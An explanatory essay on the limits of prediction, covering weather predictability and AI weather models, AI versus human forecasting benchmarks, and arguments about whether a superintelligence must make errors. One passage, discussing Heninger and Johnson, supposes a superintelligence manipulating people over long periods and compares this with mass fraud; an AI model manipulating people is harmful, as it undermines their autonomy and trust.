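In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) took the model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses for its daily forecasts and ran it ten times from slightly different starting conditions for each of six dates. When the starting differences matched the real uncertainty in today's data, the runs took 10 to 12 days to become as unlike each other as randomly chosen weather for the season. Reducing those differences to a tenth of their size extended this to 14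 to 15 days.

One of their forecasts, made 15 days ahead, missed the unusual cold in northern Europe on 8 January 2016. Another run, which differed at the start by only a tenth of today's uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather there and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were in fact near or above normal.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting today's initial error by 20% would buy about one more day of useful forecast, and cutting it by half would buy two. A tenfold cut would buy three to five days. After that, even perfect data might add only hours or minutes. They fitted the growth of the error with the equation

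dε/d*t* = (*a*ε + *b*)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum. The term *a*ε gives exponential growth, and (1 − ε) slows that growth as the error nears its maximum. The constant *b* represents the error that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep adding, even when the forecast starts with no error.

To see the effect of *b*, take *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.001 per day, and suppose that a forecast becomes useless when ε reaches 0.5. These values are only for illustration.

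| Starting value of ε | Size of initial error, compared with the first row | Useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | the same | 8.8 days |
| 0.0001 | one tenth | 12.3 days |
| 0 | none | 12.4 days |

The tenfold improvement buys three and a half days, and removing all the remaining error buys another two hours or so.

The limit is much shorter for small features. Zhang and colleagues found that runs with tiny initial differences differed completely in features smaller than 200 km in under three days, and in those smaller than 1,000 km in under ten. The limit applies to single, definite forecasts. Averaging many runs cancels some of the random error, and Vonich and Hakim cite work that found skill in such averages up to about 23 days ahead. Further out, a forecaster can only say how often it rains at that time of year.

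These experiments compare a model with itself, so they measure the limit of the real atmosphere only if errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues checked one pair of forecasts with an American model that has a finer grid, and the errors grew at a similar rate. Other researchers doubt that the smallest features matter so much in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied forecasts of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were greatest in the largest features. They suggest that these errors, rather than tiny ones that spread to larger features, may often limit a regional forecast.

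### Starting conditions chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind AI weather model trained on decades of records. They looked for starting conditions that would have made its forecasts accurate.

For each date, the researchers began with the standard record of the weather, ran GraphCast forward and compared the forecast with the actual weather. GraphCast is a neural network, so they could calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the final error. They adjusted all the starting values slightly in the direction that reduced the error and ran the forecast again. They did this a hundred times for a two-day forecast, then extended the forecast by three days at a time and continued adjusting.

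They made 732 such forecasts, two for every day of 2020, and adjusted each to fit the following 14 days. At ten days, the mean squared error was 86% lower on average than in forecasts from the unadjusted record, so the typical error was nearly two-thirds smaller. Every forecast improved, with reductions in mean squared error ranging from 77% to 91%.

For 61 of the dates, they repeated the work with more decimal places and adjusted the forecasts to fit 32 days. These forecasts had practical skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill until day 33. A forecast is usually considered to have practical skill while its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures.

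Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the later weather. Vonich and Hakim have no method for finding the adjustments in advance. They also tried adding the average adjustment to every starting state, which a forecaster could do without hindsight. This reduced the error by only 1–2%, so almost all the improvement came from corrections specific to each date.

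The adjustments might also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting errors in the record. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a Huawei AI model with a different design. Pangu-Weather's average gain peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference. Even so, the result suggests that the adjustments include both real corrections and changes that help only GraphCast.

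The same method of adjustment can find tiny changes to a photograph that make a neural network misidentify it. Vonich and Hakim think their results are different, partly because they were reducing error rather than increasing it. This argument is weak because an attacker can also steer a network towards a chosen answer by reducing the distance between the network's output and that answer. The average adjustment is better evidence. It strengthens the circulation of air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements independently suggest that the standard record makes part of this circulation too weak.

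Vonich and Hakim argue that if small disturbances ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state could have kept GraphCast accurate for a month. They infer that the large features of the weather are probably predictable for at least that long. But a starting state chosen with hindsight can also compensate for later disturbances, as an archer who knew a gust was coming could aim to one side. The inference is safe only if GraphCast reacts to small disturbances as the atmosphere does.

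### AI weather models without the butterfly effect

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran several forecasts from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. In ICON, a German model that solves the equations of physics, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. They also ran coarser versions of ICON with smaller and smaller starting differences. Once the differences were below about a tenth of today's uncertainty, reducing them further extended the useful forecast by less and less, and its length levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

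None of the six AI models that Selz and Craig tested reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model from Microsoft, the tiny differences grew no faster than large ones. If these models were right, every tenfold improvement in the data would extend forecasts by the same number of days, without limit. GraphCast and some others did show fast early growth, but it was spread evenly over the globe instead of concentrated where it was raining. Selz and Craig traced this growth to numerical noise, such as rounding errors in the graphics processors that ran the models. In two of the models, the fast growth disappeared when they ran on an ordinary processor.

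They attribute this to the training data, which are estimates of past weather. The errors in these estimates are about a thousand times as large as the differences between starting states in the experiment, so the data cannot teach a model what such small differences do. A model that has learned as well as possible from them should give nearly the same forecast for two nearly identical starting states. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small-scale errors.

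This weakens the case for a month of predictability, because a model without the butterfly effect should be easier to keep on track than the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim agree that GraphCast lacks the fast early growth, but they think small disturbances may have only a weak effect on large weather systems, in which case the AI models are right to leave that growth out. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more, since the AI models disagree with one another and behave in ways that make no physical sense. Nobody can test this directly, because the real atmosphere can't be rerun with one small disturbance removed.

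The disagreement matters little for tomorrow's forecast. Errors in the starting conditions are now so large that they far outweigh the butterfly effect, and Selz and Craig see no sign that the effect's absence from AI models harms their ordinary forecasts. They say it might matter in rare situations, such as when severe storms over North America upset forecasts elsewhere.

### When more detail makes a forecast worse

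Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that training on more detailed data restored something like the butterfly effect but made the forecasts worse, although one would expect it to improve them.

The researchers used Lorenz's equations for a simplified atmosphere, in which eight slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small features such as clouds. They trained some neural networks on the slow variables alone, recorded at intervals, and others on all 264 variables at every step of the simulation. When forecasting the slow variables 4.5 days ahead, with the model's time scaled to match real weather, the networks trained on complete data had errors about seven times as large as those trained on the slow variables alone.

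The networks also differed greatly in how fast small errors grew. On the same scale, the growth rates that Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured correspond to these doubling times:

| System | Time for a small error in the slow variables to double |
|---|---|
| The true equations | About 4 hours |
| Network trained on all 264 variables at every step | About 3 hours |
| Network trained on the slow variables at intervals | About 30 hours |

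A network can learn the average effect of clouds on large weather patterns without data on individual clouds. If its data does include them, it has to predict each one, and it soon gets some wrong. It builds a long forecast by feeding its own predictions back in, so these errors then disturb the large patterns.

Networks trained on coarse data can also predict past weather from present weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on real weather records to do this, and the networks kept practical skill for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards. A physics-based calculation run backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing erase small details as time passes, and reversing them magnifies every small error enormously. In the miniature atmosphere, networks trained on coarse data could predict the past, but those trained on complete data failed much as the equations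 do.

For real weather, they compared four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which predict in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts stayed skillful for 9.3 days in the 24-hour version but only 2.0 days in the one-hour version, where small errors also grew faster. This is weaker evidence that detail is the cause, because the one-hour version needs 48 steps to make a two-day forecast, and each step adds some error. Its designers also meant it only to fill the gaps between longer steps.

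These results are consistent with Good's theorem that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected result. Such a reasoner could ignore the 256 fast variables and do at least as well as with the slow ones alone. The network given all the variables did not learn to do this. When both networks predicted a single step of the same length, before errors had time to build up, its error on the slow variables was already nearly seven times that of the network given only those variables (0.038 against 0.0056).

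One likely reason is that the network's training score counted all 264 variables equally, so the eight that mattered in the comparison made up only 3% of it. The network also had to learn a much more complicated pattern with the same number of layers. And once it had predicted where the clouds would be, it used that prediction as if it were certain. An ideal reasoner would average over the possible cloud positions.

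An ideal reasoner who knew the equations would gain much from the extra variables. She could calculate the miniature atmosphere's future exactly if she had exact values for all 264 of them. Knowing only the eight slow ones, she would have to allow for every arrangement of clouds that fitted them, and her forecasts would get vaguer the further ahead she looked.

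## AI and human forecasts of world events

Nobody has equations that predict wars, elections or recessions, so a forecaster must estimate their probabilities from news, history and other people's opinions. Some of her error comes from poor judgment. The rest is irreducible error, which would remain even if she used the available information as well as possible. Its sources include chance, small causes that grow, as in the weather, and secret facts, such as a president's unannounced decision. A forecaster's record shows her total error but not how much of it better reasoning would have removed.

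### The Brier score

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)<sup>2</sup> = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.36 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

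Suppose Maria forecasts 100 events. She gives 50 of them a 60% chance, and 30 happen. She gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 happen. She is perfectly calibrated, but she is on the wrong side of 50% for 30 events, because 20 that she thought likely did not happen and 10 that she thought unlikely did.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

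| Part | What it measures | Maria's value |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Average squared gap between her probabilities and the actual frequencies | 0 |
| Resolution | Average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency, here 40% | ½ × 0.2<sup>2</sup> + ½ × 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | The score of someone who always states the overall frequency | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

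Maria's score is therefore 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20. Tom sorts the questions into the same two groups but gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. He is on the wrong side of 50% as often as Maria, but his miscalibration is ½ × 0.3<sup>2</sup> + ½ × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.05. His score is 0.25, the same as he would get by saying 50% every time.

Murphy's "uncertainty" is not the same as irreducible error, because it depends only on how often the events happen. An omniscient forecaster would have a resolution of 0.24 on these questions and a score of 0. To isolate irreducible error, suppose that the available information supports a probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*. Her expected score is

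*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>.

The first term is irreducible, and the second is the penalty for poor reasoning. If the information supports 90%, a perfect reasoner expects a score of 0.09 and someone who says 80% expects 0.10, a difference of only 0.01. Nobody can determine *q* from the results, and the perfect reasoner's expected lead would reach twice the typical effect of luck only after about 144 independent questions of this kind.

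### Narayanan and Kapoor's claim

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that high irreducible error limits performance in many areas and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". In this comparison, the humans may work in teams and use simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far surpass people at chess, where rapid calculation matters, but think few real-world tasks are like chess.

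Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is unclear how far to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A simple program could change all of Tom's 90% forecasts to 60% and his 10% forecasts to 20%, which would give him Maria's score. An AI that beat Tom only because it was better calibrated would therefore not refute a claim about people with simple tools. To refute that claim, the AI would have to be better than those people at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

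The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. Its researchers point out that earlier observers would have put it too low. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed to be the best forecasters, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and teams of superforecasters then did better still. The researchers compare this to running, where the fastest human reaches about 25 miles per hour, far below the speed of light. They also argue that humans evolved on the savanna, where there was no pressure to maximize forecasting accuracy.

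Evolution did not prepare people for noughts and crosses either, yet most adults can play it perfectly because the game leaves so little room for skill. The comparison with running works only if the limit in forecasting is also far away, which is the point in dispute. But the history shows that people have mistaken the best forecasters of their day for the best possible. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the room for improvement may not be very large.

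### Superforecasters, AI and market prices

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In July 2026 its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that AI models had likely matched the superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

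The top system, built by Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. The data therefore cannot establish whether these systems differ from the superforecasters in accuracy. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before.

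The human forecasts date from July 2024, so newer AI systems answered different questions. The organisers adjust the scores for difficulty but warn that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection matters for a claim about trained teams.

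Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are making their own forecasts or copying market prices. The prompt for each market question includes a price from ten days before the forecast is due, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much the price raises scores on the benchmark's index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The organisers' own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have scored 70.9 by repeating it unchanged.

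Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison slightly favors the market, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days after the price given in the prompt. A forecaster who copied the price in the prompt would also tend to do worse than the market.

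Two entries would pass the test if tested alone. The superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 questions, against the market's 0.100, and Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions. Dominus considers it fair to test these two separately because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's point of comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention by topping a leaderboard that used many of the same questions.

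If market prices are close to the limit, nobody can beat them by much, so these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. However, half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room for anyone to show skill. Some AI systems have also reportedly beaten markets easily. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a start-up whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, a claim Alexander believes. If the claim is true and the profit was not luck, the prices contained a good deal of reducible error, but founders whose systems lost money had less reason to talk about them.

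Good Judgment's own evidence against AI is also thin. In a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, whereas Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. They scored a perfect 0, but a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064, which is almost as good. If the cut had not come, they would have scored 1 and the 92% forecast about 0.85. A single correct forecast at 100% can't show which probability the evidence supported.

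### Pros and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks people and AI systems the same questions at the same time and hides the people's forecasts from the AI. In spring 2026, ten of its Pro forecasters answered 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The AI team combined the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

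Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores for six seasons. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would occur by chance more than 90% of the time. The spring result has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be modestly better.

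Working alone, the best people still forecast better than the best bots, but their lead has shrunk. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining a few good bots helps, but a team of all 274 summer bots did not benefit from being combined and scored −12.08 against the Pros.

AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken first and second place. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won it before. The Cup adds up points over many questions, which favours entrants who answer all of them and keep their forecasts up to date, and bots can do this without getting tired.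 Luck can also strongly affect who finishes at the top of a single contest with many entrants.

Together, these results show that people no longer have the large lead over AI that they had in 2025. They are consistent with the prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, which was only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams, because the Pro team was still level with the bots in summer 2026. Also, many of the questions were about business, technology or sport rather than geopolitics.

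### A shared ceiling or a crossing

Humans and AI would have similar forecasting scores if both had reached the limit of what anyone can predict from the available information, but also if AI were still improving fast and happened to be passing the human level at the time.

Later results could distinguish between these explanations. The bot team gained about 19 points on the Pros between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. At the same pace, it would have been roughly 7 points ahead by summer, but it only drew level. A shared ceiling would produce this levelling off, though the evidence for one is weak, because it rests on a single additional season and the bots' progress over the first four seasons was too unsteady to project. The score is also relative, so if the Pros use AI models in their research, both teams could be improving while the gap between them stays the same.

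A better test is whether the two teams agree. If both made perfect use of the same information, they would give the same probability on every question. If their scores are equal but their probabilities differ, at least one team is making mistakes, or they have different information. Either way, a combined forecast should do better. When two forecasts differ by *d*, the Brier score of their average is lower than the average of their scores by *d*<sup>2</sup>/4. If Pros and bots both scored 0.20 but always differed by 20 percentage points, the midpoint would score 0.19.

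The spring contest gives some sign that the Pros and the bots disagreed. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus also found that the bots did relatively well on numerical questions and badly on multiple-choice ones, though the samples for each type were small. If an average of the Pro and bot forecasts clearly beat both teams, that would show that neither had reached the limit.

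Human and AI forecasters can also perform equally well because they make the same mistake. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. This case alone proves little, but errors in the same direction year after year suggest miscalibration, which better reasoning could reduce.

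AI also seems to be below human level on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the Institute told Alexander that AI had probably not caught up with the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

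The Institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can replay the game many times from a saved position to observe the whole range of outcomes. The same method could measure irreducible error. If a city fell in 700 of 1,000 replays, the best possible forecast from the saved position would be about 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Any expected score above that would be due to the forecaster's reasoning, provided she could see the whole position. Real politics is harder to predict than Freeciv, and nobody can replay an election, so researchers could not infer the limit on forecast accuracy in real politics from the limit in the game.

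### The Fragile Families Challenge

Sociologists have run something close to the agreement test on individual lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes a contest based on the Fragile Families study, which followed American children from birth. The 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, collected between each child's birth and the age of nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They were given the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

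Salganik and colleagues measured how much each entry reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for every family. Maria's forecasts would do fairly well by this measure, since they reduced the error from 0.24 to 0.20, or by about 17%. The best entries reduced it by about 20% for grades and material hardship, but only about 5% for the other four outcomes. If 6% of families were evicted, predicting 6% for every family would give a Brier score of 0.0564, and a 5% reduction would lower it to about 0.0536.

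The teams used many different methods, including complex machine learning, but the best entries were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the fourth was usually the same outcome at age nine. The teams also tended to make similar predictions and to be wrong about the same families. This suggests that the data limited their accuracy more than the choice of method did. It does not prove that they reached the limit of what can be predicted, because they all learned from the same families, and about 2,000 examples are few for 13,000 variables.

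In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families at length to look for the causes. They divide prediction error into irreducible error, which would remain even with the best possible rule for using the recorded variables, and learning error, which arises because an algorithm has to find that rule from a limited number of cases. More families or a better algorithm would reduce only the learning error.

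They trace the irreducible error to three gaps in the data. Some things that affect a child's life happen after the last survey, some are never asked about, and some are recorded only roughly. For example, a survey might record that a mother has someone to turn to for help, but not that a neighbour checks the child's homework every evening. The error is irreducible only with these variables, so a survey with better questions could lower it. But if a parent dies in an accident when the child is twelve, no survey at age nine could have recorded it, and even a perfect reasoner with those records could only have allowed for the chance of such an event.

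## Whether a superintelligence must make mistakes

A superintelligence with the Fragile Families records could not have foreseen that accident either. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition compares the intellect with humans and doesn't limit how often it may be wrong. If the best doctors misdiagnosed 10% of patients with some disease and a program misdiagnosed 0.1%, the program would greatly outperform them but still misdiagnose one patient in a thousand.

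People can already do some tasks as well as possible. In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) therefore requires a superintelligence to be either much better than every human at a task or at least optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. At noughts and crosses, for example, it would play perfectly but still only draw with a careful adult.

### From "can err" to "errs badly"

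A short argument seems to show that even a superintelligence must make mistakes:

1. Every physical agent has partial information and finite computing power.
2. An agent with these limits is wrong in some possible situations.
3. A superintelligence would be a physical agent, so it would be error-prone.

The first step is hard to deny, because nobody inside the world can collect a complete record of it, and nobody knows how to build a computer without limits. But these limits matter only when they affect the task. The program that plays checkers perfectly runs on an ordinary finite computer and cannot lose unless the hardware fails.

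The second step holds for any agent that has to act in a world it only partly observes. Jill, for example, has the same evidence whether drug B or drug C is the cure, so she cannot be sure of choosing the cure. Choosing the wrong drug for this reason is an error only by the outcome standard. Finite computing power causes other mistakes that count as errors even by the strict reading of the information-relative standard, such as overlooking a win at chess or misjudging whether a program will stop.

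The third step goes too far, because "error-prone" usually means that errors are frequent or serious. It runs together four different claims:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It can err | One possible situation in which it would be wrong |
| It will err at some time | A chance of error that does not shrink too fast as it gains experience |
| It errs often | A high error rate on the tasks it actually faces |
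| It errs badly | Errors on decisions where a great deal is at stake |

The argument establishes only the first claim. An agent that could make mistakes might never make one, even if it lived forever. Suppose its chance of a mistake is 1% in its first year and halves every year after that. These chances add up to 2%, so it has at least a 98% chance of never making a mistake. But it would have to keep improving forever. If its error rate stayed fixed and its decisions were independent, it would almost certainly make a mistake eventually.

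It may come quite soon. Suppose an agent is wrong once in a million decisions and makes ten million of them. If its errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is

(1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>10,000,000</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−10</sup> ≈ 0.00005,

so it is about 99.995% certain to make at least one, and it makes ten on average. A system that answered a million questions a day would reach that total in ten days.

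Correlated errors change this. Suppose that a million copies of the agent each face the same ten decisions and always choose alike. They make ten million decisions, with ten errors on average, as before. But the chance of any error is only about 1 in 100,000, and if one occurs, all million copies make it. Correlation makes both a record without errors and a very large number of errors more likely. It also makes the record less informative, since ten million correct decisions by identical copies amount to only ten independent observations.

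A lower error rate does not always mean fewer errors in total. If an agent makes errors a tenth as often as people do, and people hand it a hundred times as many decisions as they used to make themselves, the number of errors rises tenfold. How much harm these errors do depends on which decisions people hand over.

### The best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality, which asks only for the best program that a given machine can run, accepts some errors from the start. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines it with a formula. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the expected value of running program *l* on machine *M* in a set of environments **E**, each with its own probability. The bounded-optimal program is

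*l*<sub>opt</sub> = arg max<sub>*l* ∈ *L*<sub>*M*</sub></sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**),

where *L*<sub>*M*</sub> is the set of programs that *M* can run.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. One of their numerical examples has three decision routines and a deadline equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The figures below apply that example to the mail.

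| Time the routine takes | Chance that its reading is correct | Chance that it finishes in time | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 7 seconds | 70% | 30% | 21% |

Running the routines one after another does no better than 25%, so the best program these routines allow fails on three letters in four. Only a faster machine or better routines would help. In a more realistic simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, a well-chosen series did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The series usually had a rough answer ready if the next letter came early.

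The same definition applies to a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold any of 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> programs. Nobody knows which of these has the best expected tournament results, but at least one does, and it may still lose games.

Bounded optimality explains why an error need not come from a fault in the program, but it doesn't predict how often errors will occur. It is also different from superintelligence. The best possible program for a pocket calculator is bounded-optimal without being intelligent, and a superintelligence could waste half its computing power and still be far more intelligent than people.

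### Errors that people cannot predict

Yudkowsky proposes a standard that ignores errors nobody could have seen coming. As Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains, an agent is efficient, relative to a certain person and domain, if it never makes a real error there that the person can systematically predict. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But nobody should expect it to overestimate the number by 10%, because any reasoning that revealed the bias would also be open to the superintelligence, which could correct its estimate. In symbols,

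**E**[estimate − truth] = 0,

where **E** is an average over the person's own credences. The estimate may be far from the truth, but the person cannot tell in which direction.

Heavily traded shares are the model for this. Their prices are often wrong in hindsight, yet hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move over the next month. An agent can also be efficient in its actions, if it always achieves its own goals at least as well as it would by following the best strategy people can think of. Companies are not efficient in this sense. When a company fires its chief executive, its share price often rises at once, because many traders had long known that keeping the executive was a mistake.

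The argument from shared reasoning assumes that people have no information the agent lacks. Someone who has looked under a cup and seen a coin showing heads knows that a 50% forecast of heads is too low. The comparison with share prices avoids this problem by considering only public information. To be efficient in every domain, an agent would need the relevant facts that people have, and intelligence alone does not supply them.

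Superhuman skill does not prevent predictable errors either. The Go expert who captured KataGo's rings of stones could predict its error in game after game. An agent may even be able to predict its own error without being able to avoid it, as when a predictor has to announce its forecast to the contrary box.

In a comment on the Arbital entry, a critic objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on this standard, since a system smarter than people in only some ways could raise the same safety problems. Yudkowsky's standard is still useful against the common prediction that a superintelligence will fail through some blunder that a human can spot after five minutes' thought. Anyone who predicts this has to explain why the superintelligence would not spot the blunder too.

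### Why mistakes might persist

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind with any amount of computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. They argue that it could do little better than people at tasks people already do almost perfectly, or at tasks with a "low ceiling", which are so hard that no mind can do them well. Long forecasts of chaotic systems have a low ceiling because tiny errors grow exponentially. A superintelligence could often still predict how such a system behaves on average, though in some systems even the averages change unpredictably.

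Heninger and Johnson are particularly interested in the human brain, where single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If the brain amplifies atomic-scale disturbances until they alter a person's decisions, even a superintelligence could not always predict what that person would do, and would find it harder to manipulate them precisely over a long period. Heninger and Johnson think such unpredictability is likely for some important aspects of behaviour, but accept that the question is unsettled. Even if they are right, it might not protect people much, because a fraudster who writes to 10,000 people does not need to know which of them will reply, only that about 1% will.

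Another argument for persistent error relies on how agents learn rather than on chaos. An agent learns by trying things that sometimes fail, and once it has mastered a task it can move on to harder ones. Suppose it succeeds at 99.99% of familiar tasks and 90% of new ones, and one task in ten is new. In 100,000 tasks, it will fail at about nine familiar ones and 1,000 new ones. Further practice at the familiar tasks would hardly change the total. If every new skill leads to a harder task, the overall error rate may never fall, however capable the agent becomes.

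But an agent need not make every mistake itself. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that chess players improve most by studying grandmasters' games, guessing each move and then checking what the grandmaster played. An AI could similarly test its predictions about people against records of human conversation online. It can also practise in simulation, where failures do little harm. This works perfectly for Go, because the rules fully specify the game, but a simulation of people is only as accurate as the agent's existing understanding of them. A more intelligent successor would be even harder to simulate, because running an accurate simulation of its mind would amount to building it.

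A superintelligence could learn how small parts behave and simulate large things from them, so some optimists expect mistakes almost to disappear above a certain level of intelligence. A glass of water contains an enormous number of molecules, but they all obey the same few rules, which a superintelligence could learn from comparatively little data. That is a good reason to expect fewer errors of generalisation, but the simulation also requires the molecules' starting positions, which can't be worked out from the rules.

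### Acting without a good forecast

Even if performance on some tasks is tightly limited, much better performance is possible on others, and people may be well below even the low limits. Sotala cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, although both groups faced the same unpredictable world. Sotala also cites research suggesting that human mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. An AI with a larger working memory could consider many more.

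Whether more intelligence helps depends partly on feedback. In one list that Sotala reproduces, weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out. An AI would also lack feedback on rare events. But better tools can make more events predictable, as they did in weather forecasting, which once relied mostly on guesswork.

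Sotala concludes that an AI could not plan for every contingency, but could adapt to events faster and better than its human opponents. He therefore doubts that the limits of prediction would greatly restrict what AI can do in practice. His argument supports the claim that AI could have a large advantage over people, but it doesn't show that AI could be free from error.

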